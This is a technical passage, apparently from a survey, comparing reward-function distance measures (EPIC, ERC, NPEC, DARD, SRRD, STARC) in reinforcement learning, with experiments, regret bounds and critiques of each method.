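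The theorem is more useful for showing that regret must shrink to zero as the distance does. This holds for any transition probabilities, provided the coverage includes the transitions that the optimal policies take. Gleave and colleagues extend the result to continuous states and actions by assuming the reward changes smoothly. Without that assumption, two rewards could differ on a single path that the optimal policy follows, and the difference would not affect the distance, which averages over a continuum of transitions.

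As written, the proof of this theorem does not apply when coverage comes from a policy's rollouts, as it commonly does in practice. Step 1 relies on the picture of arrows with length 1. In *STARC*, Skalse and colleagues point out that this picture is accurate only when the coverage distribution is the same as the one used for canonicalisation, which draws states, actions and next states independently. Rollouts do not meet this condition. Skalse and colleagues also object that the bound compares regret with the size of the rewards instead of with the gap between the best and worst policies. A later section examines this objection.

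A large distance, however, does not guarantee high regret. Gleave and colleagues argue that no distance between rewards could guarantee this in every environment. In their example, the environment moves the agent to a random state whatever it does, so all policies have the same expected return and regret is zero even when one reward is the negative of the other. The argument doesn't rule out such a guarantee for one known environment.

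### Two simpler measures

Gleave and colleagues had no established method to compare EPIC with, so they built two.

*Episode return correlation*, or ERC, computes the return of each trajectory in a collection under both rewards, then applies the Pearson distance to the returns. It is quick and compares the quantity an agent maximises. However, shaping lowers each trajectory's return by the potential of its starting state. This doesn't affect the correlation if all trajectories start in the same state, because their returns all shift by the same amount. If they start in different states, ERC can give a large distance between rewards that differ only by shaping.

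The equivalent rewards R1 and R2 show this. If the agent always starts in A, the ERC distance between them is 0. If it can also start in B, deterministic policies produce six trajectories. Three of these start in B, where R2's potential of 4 lowers their returns by 4. If all six are equally common, the ERC distance rises to 0.39. Larger potentials can distort the distance more. Shaping any two rewards with the same very large potential makes their returns depend almost entirely on the starting state, which pushes the distance towards 0, while opposite potentials push it towards 1.

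*Nearest point in equivalence class*, or NPEC, searches through all the rescaled and shaped versions of R_A for the one closest to R_B in ordinary distance. It keeps R_B fixed, because a search that varied both rewards could shrink them towards zero and make any two rewards look identical. NPEC then divides the smallest distance it finds by R_B's distance from the nearest reward equivalent to zero.

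One drawback is that the distance from R_A to R_B may not equal the distance from R_B to R_A. Suppose there is no discounting and the coverage contains only steps that stay in place, so that shaping has no effect. R_A gives 0 in one state and 2 in the other, and R_B gives 1 in both. Halving R_A makes it match R_B in one state, so the distance in that direction is 0.5. No rescaling of R_B brings it closer to R_A, so the distance in the other direction is 1. A more serious drawback is that, outside small tasks, finding the best potential requires training a neural network, and the accuracy of the result depends on how well that network is trained.

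### Hand-written rewards

Gleave and colleagues first tested EPIC on reward functions whose relationships they already knew. On a three-by-three grid, a reward called Sparse and a rescaled, shaped version of it called Dense look very different but have an EPIC distance of 0. Path and Cliff, the two grid rewards from the first section, have the same optimal policies until the floor becomes slippery. Their EPIC distance is 0.27, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.85.

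In PointMass, the line task from the first section, the agent accelerates left or right and tries to reach the middle. One reward gives 1 near the middle and 0 elsewhere, and another is a shaped version of it. Each comes with and without a penalty for effort. The shaped and unshaped rewards are equivalent if both or neither include the penalty, so there are two equivalent pairs. EPIC's estimates for both pairs were below 0.001. For one pair, ERC gave 0.56 and NPEC gave 0.58, which would suggest that the rewards have little in common.

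The table adds ERC and NPEC to the first section's timings for 25 comparisons among five PointMass rewards. The last column gives the width of the widest 95% confidence interval.

| Method | Computing time | Widest interval |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC, batches of 4,096, 3 runs | 17 seconds | 0.023 |
| EPIC, batches of 32,768, 30 runs | 1 hour 52 minutes | 0.006 |
| ERC, 131,072 episodes | 23 minutes | 0.016 |
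| NPEC, 3 runs | 8 hours 16 minutes | 0.316 |
| Training policies, 3 runs | 4 hours 6 minutes | – |

The paper's main text lists 31 hours for NPEC, but NPEC is the slowest method by either figure. ERC's narrow interval doesn't show that ERC is accurate, because the interval can be narrow around a wrong answer.

ERC did better on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, where the rewards all had similar shaping. EPIC gave a distance of around 0.71 between every reward for running and every reward for backflips, as if they were unrelated. ERC gave a smaller distance when both rewards favored movement in the same direction. EPIC compares rewards one transition at a time, so it can miss a similarity that appears only in the total reward over an episode. Gleave and colleagues say ERC may be attractive in some circumstances but warn against using it alone.

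### Learned rewards in a maze

The most important test of EPIC is whether it predicts how well policies will perform. In PointMaze, an agent has to get around a wall to reach a goal. Gleave and colleagues learned four rewards for this task, using data generated from the true reward:

- **Regression** learned from the true reward values of individual transitions.
- **Preferences** learned from comparisons between short trajectories.
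- The other two, whose retrained policies did so badly in the first section, came from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL). One depends only on states, the other on states and actions.

They measured each reward's EPIC distance from the true reward under three coverage distributions. The first came from a policy that acts at random, the second from an expert policy, and the third from a mixture that switches between the two at random moments. They then trained policies on each reward, both in the original maze and in one with the wall moved, where a policy trained in the original maze would run into it. The last row of the table shows a reward they built to make EPIC give a misleading distance.

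| Reward | Distance, random | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | Return, original maze | Return, changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
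| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Of the four learned rewards, the two with EPIC distances of 0.1 or less produced policies about as good as those trained on the true reward, and the two with distances above 0.4 produced poor ones. This was also true in the changed maze, although all the distances were computed in the original one. EPIC ranked the four rewards in the same order under all three coverage distributions. The simpler measures, NPEC and ERC, varied much more with coverage. Under random coverage, the NPEC distance from the true reward was 96 times as large for the states-only AIRL reward as for the preference reward, but under expert coverage it was only twice as large. For ERC, the ratio fell from 22 to about 1.5.

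There are only four rewards, and they fall into two widely separated groups. Within the good group, the distances did not predict which reward would do better. The preference reward was about twice as far from the true reward as the regression reward, but its policies scored higher in the changed maze. They also scored higher than policies trained there on the true reward, probably because the preference reward happened to be easier to learn from.

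As the reward models trained, their EPIC distance from the true reward fell together with the regret of policies trained on them. *STARC* reports a wider test on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, where EPIC distance had a correlation of 0.78 with regret.

### The Mirage reward

Mirage is identical to the true reward except near one spot, far from the agent on the other side of the wall, where it gives more reward than the real goal does. Policies trained on it did about as badly as those trained on the worst learned reward. Yet under random coverage its distance from the true reward was only 0.017, smaller than for any of the learned rewards, and under expert coverage it was nearly zero. The random policy rarely gets past the wall, and the expert goes directly to the goal, so neither visits the spot often enough for the error to affect the distance much.

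The mixture gives a distance of 0.397. Its expert steps take the agent around the wall and its random steps make it wander there, so it reaches the mirage fairly often.

Training a policy would also have exposed the problem. The rollout method has an advantage here because training favors high rewards, which tends to lead the policy to errors like Mirage, whereas a coverage distribution includes them only if the designer anticipates them or gets lucky. In PointMaze, Gleave and colleagues covered the error by using an expert policy they had trained on the true reward. A designer without a true reward could add transitions from a policy trained on the candidate reward, which would probably reach the mirage, but this requires some of the training that EPIC is supposed to avoid.

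### Choosing the coverage

Gleave and colleagues recommend a distribution that broadly covers all plausible transitions. They warn in their slides that narrow coverage makes rewards look too similar and very broad coverage makes them look too different. They repeated the PointMaze comparison with four deliberately poor distributions to see how much harm a bad choice could do.

One of these draws states and next states independently, so most of its transitions are physically impossible. Under this coverage, the regression reward's distance rose from about 0.03 to 0.40, although the order of the four learned rewards stayed the same. Another, called Jail, confines a random policy to a tiny square away from the goal. Under Jail, the regression reward's distance was 0.71, the level expected for a reward unrelated to the true one, and it ranked behind one of the AIRL rewards. Here narrow coverage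 made a good reward look bad, which is the opposite of what the slides warn about. This is probably because the true reward hardly varies inside the square, so small errors dominate the correlation.

The paper says that EPIC's ranking changed under only one of the four distributions. Its figures show a second change, under the distribution from a policy that goes to the wrong corner, but only the two AIRL rewards swapped places. None of the four distributions exposed Mirage, whose distance was never above 0.05.

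These results suggest computing the distance under several coverage distributions instead of looking for a single correct one. A distance that stays small under all of them is better evidence that the rewards are similar than one small value, and a large change, like the one for Mirage, helps the designer see where to look for differences between the rewards. But the distance can be small under every distribution and still miss differences in a region that none of them covers.

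### How later work uses EPIC

EPIC is now commonly used to score learned rewards when the true reward is known, and Yu and colleagues consider distance measures particularly suitable for this setting. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses it to test vision-language models, which process both images and text, as reward functions. Fine-tuning brought these models closer to the true reward in every environment tested. Because EPIC ignores shaping, the paper argues that the reward models themselves improved and that the better policies were not due only to helpful shaping.

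*Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) skips canonicalisation and applies the Pearson distance directly because its rewards depend only on the state. The formula supports this. If R depends only on the current state, M(s) equals R(s), and the canonical form reduces to γ(R(s′) − m). This is the reward of the next state, shifted and rescaled, and neither change affects the Pearson distance. However, the paper computes the distance within each trajectory and then averages the results. A model could therefore get a perfect score by tracking progress correctly within each trajectory, even if it gave higher rewards to a failed attempt than to a successful one.

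*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports the weakest results for EPIC, the near-zero correlations with policy scores described in the first section. On one set of tasks, the rewards written by three of the four search methods had distances of about 0.2, and those written by the fourth had distances of about 0.3. Over five rounds of search, the distance fell significantly in only 1 of 40 combinations of method and task, and rose in 10.

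This need not contradict the PointMaze results, where the distances ranged from 0.03 to 0.93. EPIC may distinguish a good reward from a bad one but fail to rank several decent ones. The coverage may also have contributed, because its 1,024 transitions came from competent policies and so included few of the clumsy early steps where a reward has to guide a policy that is still learning.

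## What if some transitions are impossible or were never observed?

EPIC's averages include transitions that can't happen, and these can be the great majority. Suppose an agent in a corridor of 100 cells moves one cell left or right at each step. Each cell leads to at most two others, but EPIC averages the reward for leaving a cell over all 100 cells as destinations, so at least 98% of the transitions in that average are impossible.

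A reward written as a short formula usually gives a sensible value for a jump along the corridor. A reward model trained on real steps also gives a value, but nothing in its training data determined it. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe et al.) gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. The robot's data contain nothing similar, so a learned reward for this transition is likely to be arbitrary. EPIC's averages consist mostly of such transitions.

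Sometimes the only data available is a record of observed transitions and their rewards, with no reward function to evaluate. The values EPIC needs are then missing instead of arbitrary. Researchers have proposed a modified distance for each problem.

### Drawing next states from a transition model

The Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) replaces EPIC's independent draws with a transition model, which predicts the next state from a state and an action. For a transition from s to s′, let S′ be a next state that the model predicts from s after a random action A, and let S″ be one that it predicts from s′. The new canonical form is

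C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″),

where the last three terms are averages over A, S′ and S″. DARD is the Pearson distance between two rewards in this form. The actions cover the whole available range, because a policy may try any of them during training.

If someone has shaped R with a potential Φ, the shaping changes the four terms as follows:

| Term | Change due to shaping |
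|---|---|
| R(s, a, s′) | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) |
| γR(s′, A, S″) | γ²Φ(S″) − γΦ(s′) |
| −R(s, A, S′) | Φ(s) − γΦ(S′) |
| −γR(S′, A, S″) | γΦ(S′) − γ²Φ(S″) |

The changes add up to zero. The last term has to pair S′ with S″ because the potentials of those two states don't cancel in the other three terms. But the model predicted S″ from s′, not from S′, so the transition from S′ to S″ may be impossible. When the agent in the corridor steps from cell 50 to cell 51, S′ is cell 49 or 51 and S″ is cell 50 or 52. Three of the four pairs are ordinary steps, and the fourth is a jump from 49 to 52. DARD therefore still uses some impossible transitions, but they stay close to real ones.

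### Tests on learned rewards

Wulfe and colleagues tested DARD on two simulated tasks. In Bouncing Balls, an agent has to reach a goal while avoiding balls that move at random. In Reacher, a robot arm has to bring its tip to a target. They compared the true reward with five others:

- **Shaped** is the true reward with potential shaping based on the distance to the goal.
- **Feasibility** equals the shaped reward on possible transitions and returns random noise on impossible ones.
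- **Regression** is a neural network that learned the shaped reward from transitions recorded in the task.
- **Shuffled regression** learned the same reward from data in which the researchers had mixed up the actions and next states, to match the transitions EPIC uses.
- **Preferences** is a network that learned from comparisons between trajectories.

The table shows each reward's distance from the true reward, measured with coverage from a random policy, and the true return of policies trained on each reward. The figures are averages over five runs.

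| Reward | Balls: DARD | Balls: EPIC | Balls: return | Reacher: DARD | Reacher: EPIC | Reacher: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 9.6 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 82.4 |
| Shaped | 0.000 | 0.000 | 12.0 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 78.4 |
| Feasibility | 0.000 | 0.642 | 12.2 | 0.000 | 0.529 | 83.4 |
| Shuffled regression | 0.012 | 0.014 | 11.9 | 0.031 | 0.027 | 80.4 |
| Regression | 0.028 | 0.690 | 12.0 | 0.050 | 0.182 | 82.3 |
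| Preferences | 0.110 | 0.697 | 10.8 | 0.064 | 0.165 | 32.8 |

In Bouncing Balls, EPIC put the regression and preference rewards almost as far from the true reward as an unrelated reward would be, although both produced good policies. The distances were large because the training data lacked impossible transitions. When the regression was trained on shuffled transitions, which include impossible ones, its EPIC distance fell from 0.690 to 0.014 and its return hardly changed. This fix required a formula that could label impossible transitions. People who label data by hand cannot judge what reward an impossible transition, such as a robot teleporting, should get.

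The Bouncing Balls figures are closer to a worst case than a typical one, because the researchers deliberately gave the networks inputs that are poorly behaved on impossible transitions, such as the squared distance each ball moves in one step. In Reacher, the networks received the plain states and actions, and the EPIC distances were much smaller.

Reacher also has the clearest wrong ranking. EPIC placed the preference reward, whose policies had a return of 32.8, closer to the true reward than the regression reward, whose policies had a return of 82.3. DARD ranked them correctly. EPIC's difference of 0.017 is only about one and a half times its standard error, so EPIC arguably could not distinguish the two rewards. DARD's difference is slightly smaller, at 0.014, but nearly five times its standard error. Still, DARD distances are a poor guide to how much returns differ. DARD placed the regression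 reward 0.019 further from the true reward than the shuffled regression reward, a larger gap than the one between regression and preferences, even though the regression and shuffled regression rewards led to nearly equal returns.

All of these rewards resemble the true one. To test a wider range, the researchers generated 128 rewards for Reacher by randomly weighting the distance from the target, the effort and a bonus for reaching the target. Rewards at a small DARD distance from the true one generally produced high returns. Much of this pattern came from the sign of the bonus, since an agent with a negative bonus learns to avoid the target. Some rewards close to the true one still produced poor policies because they gave little guidance during training. In earlier experiments, longer training had overcome such training failures.

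### Weaknesses of DARD

DARD works poorly when neighbouring transitions have nearly the same reward. Suppose the reward depends only on the current state. R(s) then cancels out of the canonical form, which leaves

γ × (reward of the actual next state − average reward of the next states the agent might have reached).

A robot might move one centimetre per step and have a reward equal to minus its distance from the goal in metres. The reward may range from 0 to −10, but the difference in brackets is never much larger than 0.01. A learned reward with typical errors of 0.01 would match the original almost perfectly, but DARD would compare quantities no larger than those errors.

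This happened in PointMaze, the maze task from the previous section. For a reward learned by regression, DARD gave distances of 0.195 under random coverage and 0.480 under expert coverage, while EPIC gave 0.015 and 0.034. When the researchers made each time step five times as long, the DARD distances fell to 0.016 and 0.048. PointMaze was easier for EPIC than the other tasks because its true reward does not depend on the next state. The learned reward barely depended on it either, so impossible next states had little effect on EPIC's distances. The survey by Yu and colleagues calls DARD more predictive and accurate than EPIC, which is true only of some tasks.

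Errors in the transition model can also make different rewards look alike, though they cannot make equivalent rewards look different, because the shaping terms cancel no matter which states the model predicts. Wulfe and colleagues describe a model trained on ordinary driving that never predicts a collision. With that model, two rewards that differ only in how they treat collisions might have a distance of zero, unless the recorded transitions include collisions.

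A milder version of this appeared in Reacher. Replacing the simulator with a learned transition model made almost no difference under random coverage, but under expert coverage it lowered the preference reward's distance from 0.251 to 0.210. The expert keeps the arm's tip near the target, where a small error in the predicted position can change whether the tip counts as having reached it. The learned model overestimated the tip's movements, so it often placed the tip clearly outside the target, where the rewards were easier to predict.

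Skalse and colleagues raise more basic objections to DARD. Unlike EPIC's canonical form, DARD's is not a shaped version of the original reward, because its last term depends jointly on s and s′ in a way no shaping term can. It is therefore unclear whether DARD's canonical form preserves the policy ordering, or whether two rewards with the same canonical form are always equivalent. Applying the transformation twice can also give a different result from applying it once. Wulfe and colleagues gave no bound on regret, so nobody has ruled out a pair of rewards with a small DARD distance and a very large regret.

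One counterexample is a ring of three states in which both actions move the agent to the next state. Two rewards give 0 for every possible transition. For impossible transitions, the first gives 1 after one action and 0 after the other, and the second does the reverse. Every policy earns 0 under both rewards, so they are equivalent in this environment. But with uniform coverage of all transitions, including impossible ones, the DARD distance between them is 0.998, close to the maximum of 1.

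The example depends on that coverage, because if we cover only possible transitions, every canonical reward is 0 and the distance is undefined. But the objection still applies in the corridor, where the canonical reward of even a possible step depends on the reward for a jump of three cells. Two rewards that agree on every possible step but differ on such jumps can have a positive DARD distance. This contradicts the original paper's statement that these two rewards are equivalent under DARD when the transition model is correct.

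### When rewards are missing

*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) considers the case where we have only a sample of transitions and their rewards. *Transition sparsity* means that the sample contains only a minority of the transitions needed to compute the distance. Collecting more data may not help, because some of the missing transitions may be impossible. For example, a ten-by-ten grid has 10,000 pairs of states, but an agent that moves one cell at a time in four directions can make fewer than 400 different transitions.

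The usual sample estimate of EPIC adds up the rewards for leaving a state and divides by the number of destinations in the batch, so a missing reward counts as zero. If the sample contains only a quarter of the rewards for leaving s, the estimate removes only a quarter of the potential of s.

Nyanhongo and colleagues demonstrate this in an example with eight states and one action. Every transition has a true reward of 1, plus shaping from random potentials between −20 and 20, and γ is 0.5. They drew the potentials 1,000 times and each time computed EPIC's canonical reward for the same transition, which should always be 0. The standard deviation of the estimates was 0 with all transitions present, 2.84 with about a third missing, and 7.36, more than seven times the true reward, with about 77% missing.

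The paper finds that simply dividing by the number of rewards observed generally makes all the distances more accurate when data are sparse. This division removes the whole potential of s, but the average for each state now covers a different set of next states, and the potentials of those next states remain. The Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD) adds terms to cancel them.

Its derivation begins with the form

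R(s, a, s′) + γR(s′, A, S₁) − R(s, A, S₂) − γR(S₃, A, S₄),

with averages over four sets of states. S₁ contains the observed next states of s′, and S₂ those of s, except states that end the task. S₃ contains every state in which an observed transition starts, and S₄ every state in which one ends. If Φ(S₁) stands for the average potential in S₁, and so on, shaping leaves a remainder of

γ²Φ(S₁) − γΦ(S₂) + γΦ(S₃) − γ²Φ(S₄).

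SRRD adds one reward term for each part of the remainder. S₅ contains the next states of S₁, and S₆ those of S₂.

| Added term | Part it cancels | New remainder |
|---|---|---|
| γ²R(S₁, A, S₅) | γ²Φ(S₁) | γ³Φ(S₅) |
| −γR(S₂, A, S₆) | −γΦ(S₂) | −γ²Φ(S₆) |
| γR(S₃, A, S₆) | γΦ(S₃) | γ²Φ(S₆) |
| −γ²R(S₄, A, S₅) | −γ²Φ(S₄) | −γ³Φ(S₅) |

The new remainders cancel in pairs. Six of the eight terms in the full formula use transitions from a state to its own next states, which the sample is likely to contain. The other two terms, with R(S₃, A, S₆) and R(S₄, A, S₅), pair states with the next states of other states, so many of those rewards will be missing. Some will usually be present, because S₃ includes all of S₂ and S₄ includes all of S₁. When every state can lead to every other, as in the two-state example, SRRD, DARD and EPIC have the same canonical form.

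No term in SRRD depends on s and s′ together, so the objection to DARD's last term does not apply. If S₃ and S₄ have the same distribution, its canonical form is a shaped version of R. Nyanhongo and colleagues use this to prove a regret bound like EPIC's, with a factor of 32 instead of 16 because the formula has eight terms instead of four. The bound applies to the exact distance, which requires every reward in the averages, and not to estimates from a sample with missing transitions.

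A second theorem concerns those gaps for two equivalent rewards with the same observed transitions. It assumes that almost no rewards are missing for transitions from a state to its own next states. The paper divides the shaping that remains after canonicalisation by the largest size the canonical reward could have. If M is the largest potential and Z the largest unshaped reward, this ratio is at most M/Z for EPIC, 2M/3Z for DARD and M/3Z for SRRD. This is weaker support for SRRD than it looks, because the remaining shaping has the same worst-case limit of 2M for all three distances. The ratios differ only because the formulas have different numbers of terms, each of which adds Z to the denominator. The paper acknowledges that the theorem may not predict how the distances rank in practice.

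### Experiments with sparse samples

The paper's first experiment used a 20-by-20 grid and a simplified version of Bouncing Balls. Each of 200 trials took a reward and a shaped version of it, sampled transitions from each with a random policy, and computed the distance between the two samples. The correct distance is 0. When the environment sometimes moved the agent to a random state, SRRD approached 0 with the least data, followed by DARD and then EPIC, and the differences between the methods shrank as the samples grew. When the agent could move only to neighbouring cells, the samples always covered less than 10% of all conceivable transitions. EPIC then did little better than a Pearson distance with no canonicalisation, while SRRD did much better than both.

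This experiment tests only whether a distance is near 0 for equivalent rewards, so a measure that always returned 0 would get a perfect score. The advantage depends on the rewards differing only by shaping. When the researchers added random noise of up to five times the largest reward, all the distances performed about as badly as the plain Pearson distance.

The paper's appendix also reports a less encouraging test, which compared samples of two shaped versions of a reward learned for a 15-by-15 grid. The ideal distance is again 0, but SRRD gave about 0.58 even with every feasible transition available, not far below the 0.71 for unrelated rewards. It ranged from 0.56 to 0.64 depending on which policy collected the samples. EPIC and DARD did worse, with distances from 0.63 to 0.70. An SRRD distance of 0.6 from sparse data therefore does not prove that two rewards encourage different behaviour.

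One could also fit a regression model to the observed rewards and use it to fill in the missing ones. This helped when the rewards were polynomials in the agent's position and similar features, but it made the distances less accurate for sinusoidal and random rewards. It also brings back the problem that DARD tries to reduce, since the distance again relies on guesses about transitions outside the data.

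The extra terms take more computation. With batches of 100 transitions and 100 state-action pairs, SRRD needs on the order of a million reward values and EPIC about 10,000. But the difference depends on the batch sizes. For Bouncing Balls, Wulfe and colleagues averaged over 64 actions for each of 100,000 transitions, which required about 400 million evaluations for DARD's last term, while their EPIC batches required about a billion.

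### Telling agents apart by their rewards

A useful distance must also separate rewards that differ. Nyanhongo and colleagues tested this by using rewards to identify the agents behind recorded behaviour. They divided each agent's trajectories into groups and obtained a reward for each group, either from a hand-written rule or from one of three inverse reinforcement learning algorithms. A classifier then assigned each new reward to the agent most common among its nearest neighbours under the distance being tested.

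They repeated this in seven domains: the grid, Bouncing Balls, simulated drone combat, the strategy game StarCraft II, human play of the video game Montezuma's Revenge, robot demonstrations from the Robomimic dataset, and hospital records from the MIMIC-IV database. In the hospital data the classes were groups of patients with similar diagnoses. The table gives the percentage of correct classifications, averaged over the four kinds of reward. "Plain" is the Pearson distance without canonicalisation.

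| Domain | Plain | EPIC | DARD | SRRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 72.9 | 74.0 | 76.8 | 79.5 |
| Bouncing Balls | 49.4 | 52.6 | 55.5 | 58.5 |
| Drone combat | 70.0 | 74.8 | 74.2 | 80.7 |
| StarCraft II | 72.5 | 73.7 | 74.8 | 77.0 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 67.7 | 70.1 | 69.4 | 71.8 |
| Robomimic | 81.7 | 84.5 | 82.1 | 87.1 |
| Hospital records | 56.7 | 59.4 | 57.3 | 60.9 |

Four kinds of reward in seven domains made 28 cases. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of them and than DARD in 24. It beat the plain distance in all 28. Its accuracy averaged 73.6% across all cases, against 70.0% for DARD, 69.9% for EPIC and 67.3% for the plain distance. SRRD's lead over EPIC was larger for hand-written rewards (5.5 points) than for learned ones (3.2 points). The paper attributes this difference to the shaping added to the hand-written rewards, and suggests that learned rewards may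 also differ in ways other than shaping.

The significance tests probably overstate the certainty. They treat 200 repetitions as independent, but the hospital data contain only 409 patients, so the repetitions must reuse the same people. The largest group makes up 46% of those patients, so a classifier could reach 46% accuracy by always choosing that group. The experiment shows that SRRD tends to place rewards from the same agent closer together, but it does not show that a smaller distance between two rewards means a smaller loss (regret) when one replaces the other.

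### Should a comparison include impossible transitions?

Avoiding impossible transitions has a drawback, which is why Gleave and colleagues kept them in EPIC. Suppose a delivery robot's reward model learns from data collected in a building where one door is always locked. DARD, using a transition model of that building, will rarely evaluate a step through the door. If someone later unlocks the door, we can't use a small DARD distance to predict how the robot will behave on the other side.

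The Feasibility reward in Bouncing Balls is an extreme case of this. It matches the shaped true reward on every possible transition and is pure noise on impossible ones. Its distance from the true reward is 0 under DARD and 0.642 under EPIC. Which distance is better depends on whether the environment will stay the same. Wulfe and colleagues accept that someone who doesn't know the transitions could justifiably regard two such rewards as different.

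For learned rewards, however, EPIC's warning is hard to use. Almost any reward model can give arbitrary values on transitions unlike its training data, and EPIC does not distinguish transitions that could happen from physically impossible ones. In Bouncing Balls, both rewards learned from ordinary data had nearly the same large EPIC distance, so a designer could not have learned much from either distance.

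DARD is better suited to settings where the environment changes little. Wulfe and colleagues suggest using it when a company regularly retrains a deployed reward model. The company would compare the new version with the old one on the old version's validation data. A small distance would support releasing the new version, and a large one would be a reason to inspect the transitions where the two differ.

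When the environment may change, a designer can put the likely changes into the transition model. DARD cancels shaping whatever the model predicts, so the model need not match the training environment. The designer could unlock the door in the model, add steps through it to the coverage distribution, and compute the distance again. A sharp rise would show that the reward cannot be trusted beyond the door. Skalse and colleagues similarly advise computing their own metrics with the transition probabilities of the environment where the reward will be evaluated. EPIC's regret bound also becomes tighter when the coverage distribution leaves out transitions that will never occur. But modeling changes in advance can reveal only problems caused by changes the designer has thought of.

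## Which distances guarantee that close rewards lead to similar behaviour?

EPIC and SRRD have similar bounds on regret, while DARD has none. Skalse and colleagues argue that even EPIC's bound guarantees the wrong thing. They propose two conditions that a distance between reward functions should meet, and construct a family of distances that meet both, the *STARC metrics* (short for Standardised Reward Comparison).

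### Soundness and completeness

The first condition is that a small distance should rule out a large loss. Let J(π) be the expected return of a policy π under the true reward R, and J′(π) its expected return under another reward R′. A distance d is *sound* if there is a constant U such that, for any two rewards and any two policies with J′(π′) ≥ J′(π),

J(π) − J(π′) ≤ U × (max J − min J) × d(R, R′).

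π could be the agent's policy before some training on R′, and π′ its policy afterwards, provided the return under R′ has not fallen. The left-hand side is then the loss under the true reward. Soundness covers every pair of policies, so it applies even if training stops before reaching an optimal policy, whereas EPIC's original bound covers only optimal policies.

The term max J − min J is the gap in return between the best and worst policies under the true reward. In the notification app from the first section, the best policy had a return of 10 and the policy trained on clicks had 7, a regret of 3. If the worst possible policy has a return of −290, that regret is 1% of the gap. If the worst possible policy has a return of 7, the regret is the whole gap, and no policy could do worse than the one trained on clicks. The regret alone is 3 in both cases, and it changes whenever someone rescales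 the reward.

The second condition is that a large distance should be a sign of real danger. A distance is *complete* if there is a positive constant L such that, for any two rewards, some pair of policies has J′(π′) ≥ J′(π) and

J(π) − J(π′) ≥ L × (max J − min J) × d(R, R′).

Completeness also requires the distance between two rewards to be zero if, under each reward, all policies have the same return. Without completeness, a distance could be large between rewards that are safe to exchange, leading a designer to reject good rewards.

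Both conditions concern the *worst-case regret*, the largest loss over all such pairs of policies as a share of the range. In the two-state task from the second section, moving to B and staying there has a return of 2 under R1 and 1 under R3. A random policy that leaves A with probability 0.4 and always leaves B also has a return of 1 under R3, but only 0.67 under R1. Training on R3 could therefore replace the first policy with the second, which would lower the return under R1 by 1.33. Returns under R1 range from 0 to 2, so the worst-case regret is 1.33/2, or 0.67. If we compare only the optimal policies, the loss is 0.33 of the range.

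### Building a STARC metric

Like EPIC, a STARC metric has three steps. The first maps all rewards that differ only by potential shaping or next-state redistribution to one standard representative, which removes more than EPIC's first step does. The second divides this representative by its size, and the third measures the distance between the results for the two rewards being compared.

Skalse and colleagues call their most practical method for the first step *value-adjusted levelling*. It begins with any fixed policy π, which can be a bad one. Let V(s) be the expected return from state s when the agent follows π and collects the reward R. The canonical form is

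C(R)(s, a, s′) = the average of R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′) − V(s),

where the average is over the next states S′ that action a can lead to, weighted by their probabilities. The result doesn't depend on s′, because the averaging has levelled the rewards for an action's different outcomes. This removes next-state redistribution. Shaping with a potential Φ lowers V(s) by Φ(s), so the two value terms cancel the two shaping terms.

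The canonical form is the agent's gain from taking action a once and then following π, compared with following π from the start. For the two-state task, let π be the policy of always staying in the current state. Under R1, V is 0 in A and 2 in B. The gain from moving is then 1 + 0.5 × 2 − 0 = 2 in A and 0 + 0 − 2 = −2 in B.

| Action | C(R1) | C(R2) | C(R3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
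| Move from A | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Stay in B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Move from B | −2 | −4 | 1 |

These numbers also appear in the second section's formulas for expected return, which are 2u − 2v, 4u − 4v and u + v. Here u is the number of moves out of A, and v is the number of moves out of B.

The second step scales each column to length 1, which makes the columns for R1 and R2 identical. The third step measures the straight-line distance between columns, which is 1.41 for R1 and R3. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) halves this distance to keep it between 0 and 1, so R1 and R3 are 0.71 apart. The paper puts the distance between almost all pairs of rewards close to 0.5, but random rewards in a large environment are nearly at right angles, where the formula gives about 0.71.

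Each step has alternatives. Size can be measured by the sum or the maximum of absolute values instead of ordinary length, and the third step can measure the angle between the two rewards. The first step can also pick the smallest reward in each equivalence class. This *minimal* representative gives tighter bounds, but Skalse and colleagues left it out of their experiments because it required too much computation.

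### What the theorems guarantee

Skalse and colleagues proved that every STARC metric is sound and complete, and that it is zero exactly when the two rewards order all policies identically.

The proof of soundness first shows that when two standardised rewards are close, any policy's returns under the two differ by at most a small amount. Switching to a policy that does at least as well under the second reward can therefore lower the return under the first by at most twice that amount. Finally, the proof converts this bound to the original scale by multiplying it by the size of the canonical reward. That size is at most a constant times the difference in return between the best and worst policies, because canonicalisation has removed every part of the reward that does not affect the policy ordering.

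Completeness follows because the polytope of visit frequencies has an interior and so contains a small ball. If the directions of the two rewards are separated by an angle θ, the plane that contains both directions and passes through the ball's centre cuts the ball in a circle. One diameter of this circle joins two policies that have equal returns under the second reward but whose returns under the first differ in proportion to sin θ. If θ is more than 90 degrees, other pairs of policies lose even more return under the first reward. Every STARC distance equals the angle between the projected rewards up to constant factors, so the worst-case regret has to grow with the distance.

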